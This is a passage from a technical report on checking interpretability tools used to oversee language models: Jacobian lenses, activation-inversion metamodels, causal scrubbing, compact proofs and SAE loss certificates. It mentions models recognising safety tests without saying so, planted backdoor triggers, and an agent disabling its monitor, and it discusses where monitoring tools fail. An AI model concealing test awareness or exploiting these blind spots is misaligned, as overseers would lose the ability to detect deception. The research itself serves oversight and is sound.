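*J* is estimated from data but not optimised, meaning that no step adjusts it to improve a score. The published software makes this less clear. One collection of ready-made lenses, *jacobian lens*, describes them as "pre-fitted" and "trained", and another of the same name includes code whose "fit" step takes 100 prompts from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. According to Anthropic's description of the method, that step takes an average.

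This matters because an SAE can get a better score by learning the wrong features, whereas a J-lens has no score to improve. Researchers do train the tuned lens, an older method, to match the model's final output, and it tends to show the final answer early instead of the intermediate steps. An average is also easier to check. *JLence*, an independent reproduction written from the description alone, compared its derivatives with the effects of small changes to the activations, and the two agreed to within about 1% to 2%.

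The average can still mislead. Suppose raising one entry of an activation changes the score for "test" at a rate of 3 in one prompt and 1 in another. The lens averages these to 2, which is wrong for both prompts but has the right sign. If the rates are 3 and −3, the average is 0, so the lens shows no connection even though the entry matters in both prompts. The averages also depend on which prompts are used, but Anthropic's researchers report that their main findings held when they varied the number of contexts.

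Experiments show that the concepts the lens detects often affect the model's answers. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to think of a sport, "Soccer" ranked highly in the lens just before it answered. The researchers swapped the lens direction for soccer with the one for rugby, and the model answered "Rugby". They then repeated the experiment with many concepts, splitting each concept's direction into a part made from a few lens directions and a remainder. Swapping the lens part put the new word among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for the remainder, even though the lens part contained only 6% to 7% of the variance.

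The lens has shown words such as "fake" and "fictional" when a model recognised a safety test without saying so in its output, and removing these representations sometimes revealed harmful behaviour. But lens directions account for at most a tenth of the variance in activations. The basic lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. So even if "fake" doesn't appear, the model may represent its suspicion in some other way. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which an outside researcher wrote at Anthropic's request, calls the lens an imperfect approximation. The reviewer still thinks it could become a standard tool for auditors, comparable to SAEs or NLAs but easier to make.

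### Models built to be interpretable

Developers can also change the target model so that it needs less interpretation. An early attempt at Anthropic replaced part of the MLP with a function called SoLU, which discourages neurons from mixing concepts. This made the model perform worse, but adding a rescaling step restored its performance. *Anthropic's SoLU Softmax Linear Unit* quotes a passage in which Anthropic's researchers say they later suspected that the extra step helped partly because it let superposition back in through small activations.

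Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, go further with Steerling-8B. Between the main network and the final step that scores possible words, they insert a layer of named concepts. The score for each word is then a sum:

score = contributions of the named concepts + contribution of everything else

If "law" contributes 1.5 to the score for "guilty", "crime" contributes 0.8 and the unnamed remainder contributes 0.4, the score is exactly 2.7. The contributions add up to the score whatever the parameters are. A user can see how much of the score came from the unnamed remainder, and can suppress "law" by removing its contribution.

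The extra layer contains 4% of the model's parameters. On average, Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. As computation increased a thousandfold, the performance lost by using the concepts stayed roughly constant, while measures of interpretability improved.

The design fixes the sum, but training determines when the concept "law" is active. An ordinary large network calculates the concept strengths, and the formula doesn't show how. The labels also come from a trained model. Madsen and colleagues extracted over 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and trained an annotator to mark them in more than a trillion tokens. If the annotator consistently mislabels something, the model learns the mistake.

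So the result of training is now in the model being overseen instead of in a separate tool. This has an advantage, because the concept layer is part of the computation that produces the answer, whereas an SAE is only an approximation made afterwards. But the annotator labels what a text is about, so a "deception" concept learned from these labels would be active for a story about a swindler. That would not assure us that it was active when the model itself was lying.

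## Which single readings can be checked without trusting the tool?

Users of the gcd program don't have to establish that it is reliable, because each answer comes with a certificate they can check. If a single output of a trained instrument came with such a certificate, an overseer could rely on that output without knowing how accurate the instrument is in general.

Some outputs can already meet the four conditions for trusting a result without trusting its producer, but only for modest claims. For example, anyone can recompute a probe's score or an SAE's reconstruction error, but this only checks the arithmetic and doesn't tell the overseer whether the target model is deceptive. A more useful certificate would establish something about the model itself.

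### Text that activates a direction

Researchers who search a collection of text for the passages that most strongly activate a direction can find only what the collection contains. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, trained a language model to write such passages instead. They call it a *Maximally-Activating Example Metamodel* (MAEM). It starts as a copy of the target, Qwen3.6-27B, takes in a direction *v* and writes a short text *x*. The original target then reads the text, which gets the score

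*s*(*v*, *x*) = max over *t* of cos(*v*, *h*ₜ(*x*))

where *h*ₜ(*x*) is the target's activation at token *t*, after layer 42. If a three-token text has cosine similarities of 0.1, 0.87 and 0.3 with *v*, its score is 0.87. The MAEM first learned from pairs of directions and texts, and then from reinforcement learning that rewarded high scores. Nobody had to label what any direction meant.

The researchers subtracted the average activation before measuring similarity, because all activations share a large component that would otherwise raise every score. They then tried to match 400 activations from passages the MAEM had not seen in training.

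| Source of the text | Average similarity to the target activation |
|---|---|
| MAEM, one text | 0.80 |
| MAEM, best of 64 texts | 0.87 |
| NLA explanations | 0.64 to 0.74 |
| Best match in 10 million tokens of web text | 0.60 |

On a second set of 486 activations, the MAEM scored 0.76 to 0.85 and the search scored 0.57. When the researchers gave the MAEM random directions, its texts scored about 0.05, so not every direction yields a high score. The texts also read naturally. An independent language model assigned them slightly higher probabilities than the original passages.

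The researchers also tested the MAEM on 512 features from an SAE it had not been trained on. A batch of eight texts activated the intended feature 89% of the time. For 6.5% of the features, none of 64 texts did.

### What the score proves

A MAEM text meets all four conditions. The claim is exact: this text gives this model, at layer 42, an activation with a similarity of 0.87 to *v*. The text itself is the certificate. The check is one forward pass, a single run of the target model, and uses nothing from the MAEM. If the text passes, the claim is true, because the check measures what the claim states. This holds even if an adversary wrote the text or someone picked it as the best of a million attempts.

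But the claim is only that some text activates the direction, and overseers usually want to know something about all texts, such as whether only deceptive ones activate a certain feature. One non-deceptive text that activates the feature would refute that, but no single text can prove it.

One feature in the study shows how a wrong label can survive the check. The MAEM generated texts about analyses that identified "dozens of known compounds", and one of these texts activated the feature more strongly than anything in 10 million tokens of web text. A language model given 16 of the MAEM's texts labelled the feature as a template about discovering compounds. But the web passage that activated the feature most was about genes for 81 diseases, including forms of epilepsy. A label based on web passages described scientific findings in general and predicted the feature's activity much better. The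 MAEM's texts activated the feature but covered only a small part of what it responds to.

Labels based on MAEM texts recognised 38% of the held-out passages that activated a feature, compared with 71% for labels based on web text. They were better at rejecting passages that did not activate it, but worse overall. De Schamphelaere and colleagues think the main reason is that the MAEM's texts for a feature are too similar, since training rewards the single best text rather than variety. The comparison also somewhat favours the web-based labels, because the test passages came from the web too.

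When *v* is a whole activation rather than a single feature, a text can score high and still omit the detail an overseer cares about. Suppose the target's activation is (0.96, 0.28), where the first entry represents a planned shutdown and the second a suspicion of being tested. A text about a real shutdown might produce (1, 0). Its similarity to the target's activation is 0.96, higher than the averages in the table, even though the suspicion is missing.

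A text can also contain a correct detail that the check doesn't cover. One prompt asked for the capital of the largest island nation without naming Indonesia. Most of the MAEM's texts named it, which suggests that the model had worked out the country. But the similarity peaked at the word "at" near the end of the text and was close to zero at "Indonesia". Another prompt referred to the country most famous for Carnival, meaning Brazil, but seven of the MAEM's eight texts named Jamaica.

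### Correct readings that fail the check

As with the gcd program, a failed check shows only that the user still lacks a proof. De Schamphelaere and colleagues planted 32 backdoors in the target, each making a trigger word such as "Norway" lead to unrelated words such as "rage, hate, destroy". Each backdoor adds one direction to the activations. When the MAEM was given that direction, 85% of its texts mentioned the hidden words, compared with about 2% of the closest web passages. The 85% is an upper bound, because the researchers tried each direction and its opposite and kept the better result.

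The similarity scores ranked the worse method higher. Even the best MAEM texts averaged 0.066, about what a search finds for a random direction, while the web passages reached 0.088. An overseer who filtered out low-scoring texts would therefore have discarded the right answers.

The MAEM's failures to activate features are equally inconclusive. In a larger sample, the features that none of its eight texts activated had typically been active thousands of times in ordinary web text. Many were rare or depended on a document's layout, such as a position in a template. The MAEM missed 38% of template features but only 1.6% of topic features. A language model given 16 web passages for each feature, instead of the feature's direction, activated more features than the MAEM did. A MAEM may therefore give an overseer a text that verifiably activates a "sabotage" feature, but its failure to find one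 never proves that no such text exists.

### Removing and swapping activations

A MAEM text shows what drives a direction, but not whether the model uses that direction. Researchers test this by altering the activations during a forward pass and observing whether and how the output changes. Like the MAEM's check, these tests measure the target directly.

The simplest check is *ablation*, which removes a component or sets it to its average value. If the answer stays the same, the model did not need that component for that input. This result can mislead when the model has a backup. Suppose a model refuses a request if either of two neurons is active, and both are. Removing either one leaves the refusal in place, so the two tests would suggest that neither neuron matters. A changed answer can mislead too, because the removal may put the model into a state it never normally enters and disrupt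 something unrelated.

Swapping in an activation from another input keeps the model closer to its normal states. Suppose a model prefers "are" to "is" by 4 points after "The parents", and by −4 points after "The parent". Researchers run the second phrase but copy in one component's activation from the first, and the preference rises to 2. The usual score is the share of the gap that the swap closes:

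(2 − (−4)) / (4 − (−4)) = 0.75

Mechanistic Validity's *Structural Causal Models (Pearl Causal Hierarchy)* explains that a high score means the component is causally important. A high score does not rule out that other sets of components would also score highly, and without a comparison with random components, it does not show that the effect is specific. The score also depends on which prompts the researchers choose.

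Swaps can also test a claim about the steps of a calculation. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) provides the theory by defining when a simple algorithm faithfully simplifies a network. Suppose someone claims that a network adds three numbers by first storing the sum of the first two. Researchers run the network on 1 + 2 + 3 and on 4 + 5 + 6, then copy the supposed stored value from the second run into the first. If the claim is right, the network should now answer 9 + 3 = 12. If it still answers 6, the claim is wrong for that pair of inputs. An answer of 12 supports the claim for that pair, but the network might calculate differently with larger numbers. Stanford AI Lab also notes that researchers have to choose which hypotheses to test, and may miss the real structure if they choose the wrong ones.

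Researchers can use such interventions to check an NLA explanation. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", the edited explanation contained the word "mouse", so the edit might simply have made the model more likely to say "mouse", whatever it had been planning. Their second experiment avoids this problem. A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt said that even numbers earned a reward. Claude nearly always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and turned the difference into a change in the activations. Claude then gave odd numbers more often, and a random change of the same kind had less effect. The edit did not mention the new answer, so the result is better evidence that the explanation had captured something about the reward.

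How researchers intervene also affects the result. In the rhyme experiment, adding the difference to Claude's activation often worked, but replacing the activation with the edited version had no effect. Someone who had tried only replacement might have concluded that the explanation was wrong.

### Causal scrubbing

*Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, describes a systematic way to test claims about whole circuits. Causal scrubbing starts from a hypothesis about what information each part of the model holds and how the model combines it. If the hypothesis is right, certain activations can be replaced with activations from other inputs, in a very large number of ways, without affecting the model's behaviour. The researchers make these replacements at random and measure whether the behaviour persists.

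For example, suppose we hypothesize that a model chooses between "are" and "is" using only whether the subject is plural. Then replacing the activations for "parents" with those for "dogs" from another sentence shouldn't make the model's predictions worse. If it does, the original activations must have held something else that the model uses, and the hypothesis is at least incomplete. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* applies the method to a small language model and to a model that classifies sequences of parentheses.

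In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023) tested the method on artificial networks whose workings they knew. It confirmed true hypotheses and could measure how wrong others were, but some false ones passed, mainly because changes in loss on different inputs cancelled out. Suppose a model has a loss of 1.0 on each of two inputs. Under a false hypothesis, the replacements lower the loss to 0.6 on one input and raise it to 1.4 on the other. The average is still 1.0, so the hypothesis seems perfect even though the model's behaviour changed on both inputs.

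Cancellation is more likely when the model is already bad at the task, because random replacements then have more room to improve its answers by accident. Comparing the results input by input would expose the problem in this example. Researchers can also search for the permitted replacements that make a hypothesis look worst, instead of choosing replacements at random.

There is some disagreement about whether causal scrubbing can distinguish two algorithms that always give the same output. In the comments on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, one reader replies that it can distinguish two methods of sorting a list if the hypothesis specifies the intermediate steps. The result therefore depends on how detailed the hypothesis is. A hypothesis that treats the whole model as one step makes almost no predictions that could fail.

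A circuit can also pass tests of this general kind while containing unnecessary parts. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* finds that for two published circuits, removing 20% of the connections made little difference to how well they approximated the model.

Interventions are much better at refuting claims than at proving them. When a swap doesn't give the predicted answer, anyone with the model can repeat that one swap and confirm the prediction failed. Successful swaps support the claim only for the cases the researchers tried.

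### Deleting claims from an explanation

An NLA explanation may make a dozen claims, and an overseer may need to know whether one of them is true. To test whether the reconstructor could help, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted one claim at a time and measured how much the reconstruction error rose. If a claim describes the activation, removing it should make the reconstruction worse.

On average, removing true claims worsened the reconstruction more than removing false ones. But removing false claims related to the text worsened it more than removing unrelated false ones, and both trends were noisy in individual transcripts. The researchers conclude that the reconstructor is "only a weak per-claim verifier".

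For example, suppose an explanation contains three claims: the text is about Korean history, it is about the Joseon dynasty, and it mentions King Jungjong, who does not appear in the text. Deleting "Korean history" might not increase the error, because the dynasty already implies it, in which case a true claim would fail the test. Deleting the king might increase the error, because his name also points to the right dynasty, in which case a false claim would pass.

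Dingeto altered claims instead of deleting them, using a released NLA for a small Qwen model. The NLA's explanations scored 0.84 for reconstruction, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But replacing a specific claim with a false one clearly affected the reconstruction for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. The true share is probably higher, because in a control test the method detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time.

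Denamganaï found that the reconstructor could barely distinguish an explanation from a copy with one false claim. Denamganaï's suggested reason is that the reconstructor is trained to rebuild an activation from a text, but never to choose between two accounts of the same activation. The false copies shared at least 96% of their wording with the original, so they unsurprisingly led to nearly the same reconstruction.

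Researchers can use a better judge, but so far the better judges are also trained models. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) used a language model as a judge to reward true claims and penalise false ones during the last part of an NLA's training. This made the claims that the judge could check against the text substantially more accurate. When they used the judge throughout training, the explanations became vague and heavily hedged. The judge still cannot check claims about the target model's plans.

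Dingeto proposes a simpler way to check explanations. An extra loss term during the target model's training keeps chosen content easy for a linear probe to read from the model's activations. A separately trained probe can then check an explanation's claims about that content. In a small model with 160 million parameters, this probe ranked true claims above false ones with an AUROC of 0.96. The AUROC was still 0.95 when an adversary edited the explanations to include false claims while keeping the reconstruction score high. When the target model was trained without the extra term, a probe did no better than chance against the same adversary.

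Using a linear probe shortens the chain of checks, because a probe is much easier to inspect than half of an NLA. But a probe works only for content that someone chose before training, and it still needs checking itself, so the regress continues.

### Is the forward pass a small core?

The checks on MAEM texts and the intervention tests rely on the target model's own forward pass rather than on another trained judge. Even a model that lies about its aims cannot deceive these checks, because the claim being checked is about what the model's parameters compute from a given text, and the checks run that same computation.

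Like a proof kernel, a forward pass is simple to specify. A short program can carry it out, since it consists of multiplications, additions and a few fixed functions repeated in each layer. But running it takes a lot of memory. At two bytes each, the target's 27 billion parameters take up 54 gigabytes, not much less than the exported proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

Unlike the proof, which the kernel checks and rejects if any step is faulty, the parameters are part of the checker. If someone loads the wrong ones, the program will usually still return a plausible number, with no warning. De Schamphelaere and colleagues had to discard some NLA outputs because their software had attached the NLA's trained changes to the wrong base model. That mistake occurred while producing texts, but it could also occur while checking them. An overseer can guard against it by comparing a digital fingerprint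 of the parameters with that of the deployed model.

Scoring the texts with the MAEM's own parameters would also be a mistake, because the MAEM could learn to write things that only it associates with the direction. The researchers therefore score the texts with the original target and do not give it the direction while it reads.

A kernel also compares symbols exactly, while a forward pass rounds its arithmetic. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, 256 + 1 rounds to 256, so (256 + 1) − 256 gives 0, while (256 − 256) + 1 gives 1. Different hardware may add the same numbers in a different order, and so get slightly different activations.

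This hardly matters for a similarity of 0.87 when the claim is that it exceeds 0.6. It can matter when a model is close to switching from one behavior to another. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that whether Claude gave even or odd numbers in the reward experiment depended partly on such numerical details, and that the result did not seem to replicate on Anthropic's public service. A checkable claim should therefore state its margin for error, the number format, the layer, the average that was subtracted, and how the software splits the text into tokens.

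Finally, checking a reading requires access to the model's parameters. Anyone can download Qwen3.6-27B and repeat the measurements, just as sceptics can write their own proof checker. When a developer keeps a model's parameters private, only the developer can run the check, and outsiders have to trust the result it reports.

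## What can be proved about an explanation or an instrument across many inputs?

A forward pass can show how a model responds to one text, but overseers mostly want to know about inputs that nobody has tried. If there are few enough possible inputs, a computer can run the model on all of them. Otherwise, someone has to prove a statement that covers them all, and knowing how the network works helps with the proof.

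### How an interpretation shortens a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on a deliberately easy task called Max-of-K, in which a small transformer is given K whole numbers and must output the largest. In the main experiment, K was 4 and the numbers ran from 0 to 63. They trained 151 networks from different random seeds. Each network has no MLP and one attention head, the part of a transformer that sets how much weight each input position gets.

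There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million. Running all of them gave an average accuracy of 99.92%. This is a proof and gives the exact accuracy, but each extra number in the input multiplies the number of cases by 64.

To find shorter proofs, the researchers first studied one network with ordinary interpretability methods. They found that its attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number that is one smaller, and copies whatever it attends to into the output. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

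This suggested a way to group the inputs. Gross and colleagues prove that a network of this design gets the input 5, 12, 40, 20 right if it gets a set of simpler inputs made from the same numbers right, such as 5, 5, 40, 20 and 12, 12, 40, 20. Each simpler input keeps the largest number and the last one, and contains at most one other number. Many inputs share the same simpler ones, so the computer has far fewer cases to check.

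The full proof consists of a mathematical argument that a certain program never returns more than a network's true accuracy, whatever the network's parameters, and a record of running that program on a particular network. The interpretation only influenced which program the researchers wrote. A wrong interpretation would make the lower bound on accuracy uselessly low, but could not make it false. An AI system could therefore propose the interpretation without anyone having to trust the system, just as nobody has to trust the producer of a formal proof.

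Gross and colleagues devised 102 proof strategies. The shortest ones examine parts of the network separately and assume the worst case for each. Those worst cases may be unable to occur together, which makes the bound too pessimistic. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts that both depend on the same number *y*. The first part is 10 when *y* is 0, and 0 when *y* is 1. The second is within 1 of 0 when *y* is 0, and within 1 of 10 when *y* is 1. The total is always at least 9. But adding the lowest possible value of each part gives 0 + (−1) = −1, because the two minima use different values of *y*.

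We can fix this by moving the second part's average for each *y* into the first part, which then equals 10 in both cases. The second part keeps only its variation of 1, so the bound becomes 10 − 1 = 9. This works well only if the second part depends mainly on *y*, which is the kind of thing interpretability research can show.

| Proof strategy | Operations | Average accuracy proved | Unexplained dimensions |
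|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1 billion |
| Group the inputs | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Examine parts separately, moving averages | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Examine parts separately, without moving averages | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |
| Also simplify the attention calculation | 2 million | 31.6% | 4,000 |

The last column counts a proof's unexplained dimensions, which are the free values someone would still need to describe the network's behaviour, assuming the structure used in the proof is correct. The researchers take a higher count to mean that the proof uses less understanding of the network. Shorter proofs tended to have fewer unexplained dimensions. Among proofs of similar length, those based on a more accurate simplification tended to give better bounds. Gross and colleagues call their evidence on both points preliminary or suggestive.

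### Why small errors ruin the bound

Any simplification leaves out part of the network, and the proof has to allow for what was left out. This allowance can make the proof's bound on accuracy worthless, as the attention calculation shows. The calculation multiplies several matrices (tables of numbers) together, and the product is very simple because its largest component, which tracks the size of a number, is about 620 times as strong as the next. A proof can use this fact if it computes the whole product, but that takes time. A shorter proof simplifies each matrix first and allows for a small error in each. Assuming the worst about how these errors combine gives a total error orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which is too large for the bound to be useful.

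For example, suppose a calculation adds 10,000 errors, each either 0.01 or −0.01. If the signs are random, the total will typically be about 1 in size, but a proof that can't rule out all the signs being the same has to allow for a total of 100 in size.

Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the errors in a neural network do not accumulate, and they regard this as a key obstacle to scaling their method. A complete understanding of the algorithm would not remove this obstacle, because the errors come from whatever the algorithm leaves out. Their networks were also far simpler than a language model, with one layer, no MLP and a task that has an exact right answer.

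### Choosing between two explanations

A follow-up used the same approach to settle a disagreement between two research teams. Both teams had studied the same kind of small network, trained to combine two elements of a mathematical group. For example, a network might work out the result of rearranging five objects in one way and then in another. The teams reached different conclusions about which algorithm the networks used.

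Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both earlier teams had missed and turned the explanations into proofs. Their program builds an idealised network that follows an explanation exactly and calculates how far the right answer's score is ahead of the others. It then calculates a maximum difference between the real network's scores and the idealised network's. If that difference is too small to overturn the lead, the real network must also give the right answer.

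For rearrangements of five objects, the researchers used the new explanation to prove that 45% of the trained networks were at least 95% accurate. This was about three times faster than trying every input, a modest speedup given that there are only 14,400 possible inputs. They could not get a useful bound from the earlier explanations alone. Comparing the bounds is a better test than asking which explanation sounds more plausible, though a weak bound doesn't show that an explanation is false.

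### Circuits that hold across a region

Researchers find most circuits by testing on a sample of inputs, and a circuit can match the model on every sampled input but fail on nearby ones. Suppose a model computes 3*x* + 10 × ReLU(*x* − 1) and a proposed circuit keeps only the 3*x* term. Both give 3 at *x* = 1, but at *x* = 1.1 the model gives 4.3 and the circuit gives 3.3.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use neural-network verifiers to rule this out. A verifier is a program that calculates limits on a network's outputs across a whole region of inputs. The researchers join the full network and the circuit into one network with a shared input, then use the verifier to try to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a chosen tolerance. They start with every component included and try removing one at a time, keeping a removal only if the verifier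 can prove that the remaining circuit still matches the full network within that tolerance.

They tested this on four image networks and compared the results with circuits chosen by sampling, each of which took less than a second to find.

| Network's task | Components in the network | Average circuit size, sampled and proved | Sampled circuits that held across the region | Time to find a proved circuit |
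|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 and 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 and 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Everyday objects | 72 filters | 16.5 and 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 filters | 5.8 and 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

All the proved circuits hold throughout their regions by construction, and most are only slightly larger. Each region contains infinitely many inputs but is small. In the digit experiment, each circuit covered three images and every image that differed from one of them by at most 0.01 in each input value. When the researchers raised the limit to 0.05, the proved circuits grew to an average of 28.8 of the 31 neurons, which is almost the whole network.

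A second guarantee concerns the components outside the circuit, which researchers usually set to zero or an average during a test. Hadad and colleagues instead prove that the circuit matches the model for every set of values those components can take on inputs in the region. Only 58.0% of the digit circuits found with zeros and 55.7% of those found with averages met this standard.

The third guarantee limits the circuit's size, and it has several versions. In one of the paper's toy examples, component A gives the right answer by itself, while B and C cancel each other out. Removing any one component from the circuit made of A, B and C breaks it, so a one-at-a-time test would call it minimal. But B and C can be removed together, because A works alone. A stricter version requires that no group of components can be removed without breaking the circuit. Hadad and colleagues prove that their one-at-a-time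 procedure meets this standard when adding components can never break a circuit that already passes. They also give conditions under which adding components can never break a circuit that meets both of the first two guarantees.

More than one explanation can meet even the stricter standard. In the same toy network, B and a further component, D, give the right answer together, but neither does so alone. They form a circuit that is minimal in the stricter sense but has no component in common with A. The strictest standard requires that no smaller circuit exists at all, which takes much longer to establish.

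These networks are very small. The digit network has 10,479 parameters in total, while Qwen3-8B has 442,368 MLP neurons. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers cannot yet handle state-of-the-art models, but expect their method to apply to more models as verifiers improve.

### Certifying that a circuit is stable

Proofs can scale much further if they are about the procedure that finds a circuit instead of the network itself. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) address the problem that changing a few examples can change which circuit researchers find. Their technique works with any existing method of finding circuits. They take a set of examples of a concept, such as photographs of crocodiles, and run the method 1,000 times, each time on a random subset that leaves out each example with probability 0.6. A component enters the certified circuit if the method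 chooses it reliably enough, with a threshold of 95% in the main image experiments.

Replacing one photograph can affect a run only if that photograph survives deletion, which has a probability of 0.4. The probability of choosing the component can therefore fall by at most 0.4, from 0.95 to 0.55, so the method still chooses it more often than not. With two replacements, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.6² = 0.64, so the probability of choosing the component could fall to 0.31. These settings therefore guarantee stability against only one change. With larger sets of examples and more deletion, the researchers could guarantee stability against as many as 59 changes. Because the probabilities are estimated from 1,000 runs, each guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence.

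The method runs on standard image networks and on GPT-2 Small, where the certified circuits had up to 80% fewer connections than ordinary ones at the same accuracy or better. Hadad and colleagues' proofs are far from covering such networks, but they also guarantee something different. Here, a certificate depends on how consistently a component is chosen across runs, so if every crocodile photograph included water, a component that detected water could earn one. Anani and colleagues therefore claim more than the theorem proves when they write that their circuits "provably reflect the concept rather than dataset-specific artifacts".

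The certified circuits' high accuracy does not show that they explain the full image network faithfully. On one set of difficult photographs, the network was right 7% of the time, while the certified circuits were right 94% of the time. Each circuit belongs to one class and was tested only on images of that class, so a circuit that always answered "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles. A circuit so much more accurate than the network may be a good crocodile detector, but it cannot faithfully explain why the network usually gets these images wrong.

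### A certificate for a sparse autoencoder

These guarantees are not about trained instruments, but Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, provide a guarantee for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They replace a language model's activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstructions of them and run the rest of the model as usual. If the SAE preserves the information needed to predict text, the model should still predict it well.

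They measure prediction by the average loss in bits, where the loss on each prediction is −log₂ of the probability the model gave to the correct next token. A probability of 1/8 gives a loss of 3 bits. GPT-2 Small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so guessing uniformly gives a loss of log₂ 50,257, or about 15.6 bits.

The loss has no upper limit, because a model can give the correct token a probability arbitrarily close to zero. The certificate requires a limit, so the researchers mix the model's probabilities with a uniform distribution. With a smoothing of 0.1, the new probability is 0.9 times the model's own plus 0.1/50,257. The loss then always lies between about 0.15 and 18.94 bits, a range (Δ) of 18.79 bits.

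The derivation compares the original model with two altered ones. The first uses the SAE's reconstruction. The second, called the *proxy*, does the same but can use only features that were active on an earlier set of texts.

1. The original model's true average loss is at most that of the first altered model plus *g*, where *g* is the average size of the difference between their losses.
2. The two altered models differ only when a text needs a feature that the earlier texts never activated. If this happens on a fraction *η* of texts, it can change the average loss by at most Δ*η*.
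3. Therefore the original model's loss is at most the proxy's loss + *g* + Δ*η*.

The researchers can only estimate the three quantities on the right, using *N* new samples of text, so they add an allowance for bad luck. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average when every value lies in a known range. If the whole certificate may fail with probability δ, each of the three estimates may fail with probability δ/3, and the allowances add up to

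Δ × (2√(ln(3/δ)/2*N*) + √(ln(6/δ)/2*N*))

The 6 appears because the estimate of *g* uses a two-sided version of the inequality. For *N* = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the first square root is √(ln 60/20,000) = 0.0143 and the second is √(ln 120/20,000) = 0.0155. The allowance is 18.79 × (0.0286 + 0.0155), or about 0.83 bits. Quadrupling the number of samples would halve the allowance.

So the allowance is small compared with the 15.6 bits for uniform guessing. Whether the certificate means much depends mainly on the three measured quantities. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal used a smoothing of 0.5, which reduces the allowance for GPT-2 Small to 0.69 bits, and obtained these results:

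| Model | Its own measured loss | Loss of the proxy | Certified limit with 10,000 samples | Uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 7.2 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 15.6 |
| Gemma-2B | 5.9 | 6.4 | 7.7 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.3 | 6.2 | 7.9 | 17.0 |

For Llama, the certified limit is the sum of 6.21 bits for the proxy's loss, 0.92 for the reconstruction gap *g*, 0.05 for missing features and 0.75 for sampling. A stricter version of the certificate requires the estimate of the proxy's loss to hold for every set of allowed features of the same size. This version also beat uniform guessing, with about 2,000 samples for GPT-2 Small, 3,000 for Gemma and 5,000 for Llama.

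For Llama, measuring the model's own loss directly and adding a single allowance gives a limit of 5.5 bits, which is much better than the certificate's. The researchers acknowledge this. They use the SAE to find out whether its reconstruction preserves enough of the model's predictive ability for the limit to remain useful.

"Useful" here means better than uniform guessing, which is a low standard. With an SAE at layer 20 of Llama, the altered model's most likely next token matched the original's only 36% of the time, but the certificate still passed once there were enough samples. At layer 30, the tokens matched 67% of the time. At layer 4, they matched less than 1% of the time, and no number of samples would have been enough for the certificate to pass. The certificate can detect a very bad SAE, but an overseer who wanted a close match would have to demand that the limit be much lower.

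### What the SAE certificate leaves out

The certificate covers average loss on text drawn from the same source as the samples, here 32-token passages from a collection of web pages. Its derivation does not use feature labels. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also shuffled the features, assigning each feature's strength to another feature, and the reconstruction became much worse. But they point out that shuffling could have the same effect on a dictionary with no human meaning, and they explicitly exclude the meaning and causal role of features from what they call faithfulness.

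An average can also hide rare failures. Suppose a model behaves deceptively on one text in 10,000, and the SAE's reconstruction is as bad as possible on those texts. For Llama, this would add at most 17/10,000, or 0.0017 bits, to the average loss. The allowance for sampling alone is more than 400 times that increase.

The certificate also covers only the kind of text it was measured on. A certificate based on web pages, for example, gives no guarantee for the transcript of an agent that has just found a way to disable its monitor. When the researchers replaced 15% of tokens at random and measured the losses again, they still got limits better than uniform guessing, but with completely random tokens they did not. An overseer can repeat the measurement on a new kind of text, but only after collecting samples of it.

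### Explanations that assume there is no hidden structure

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which helped fund the work on compact proofs, doubts that full proofs will ever work for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, published alongside that work in 2024, explains that a proof has to allow for every way parts of a network might interact, including interactions unrelated to the behaviour in question. These allowances become so large that the result is of little use, as happened in the attention calculation.

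ARC sees this as an example of how hard it is to prove that something has no structure. Nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, though there is no known reason to expect anything else. Someone estimating the share would treat the digits as random and answer one tenth. ARC wants to allow the same kind of reasoning about networks. A *heuristic explanation* gives a best guess on the assumption that there is no structure except what someone has pointed out. If someone later finds more structure, the guess changes. On the Max-of-K networks, ARC's heuristic estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds did.

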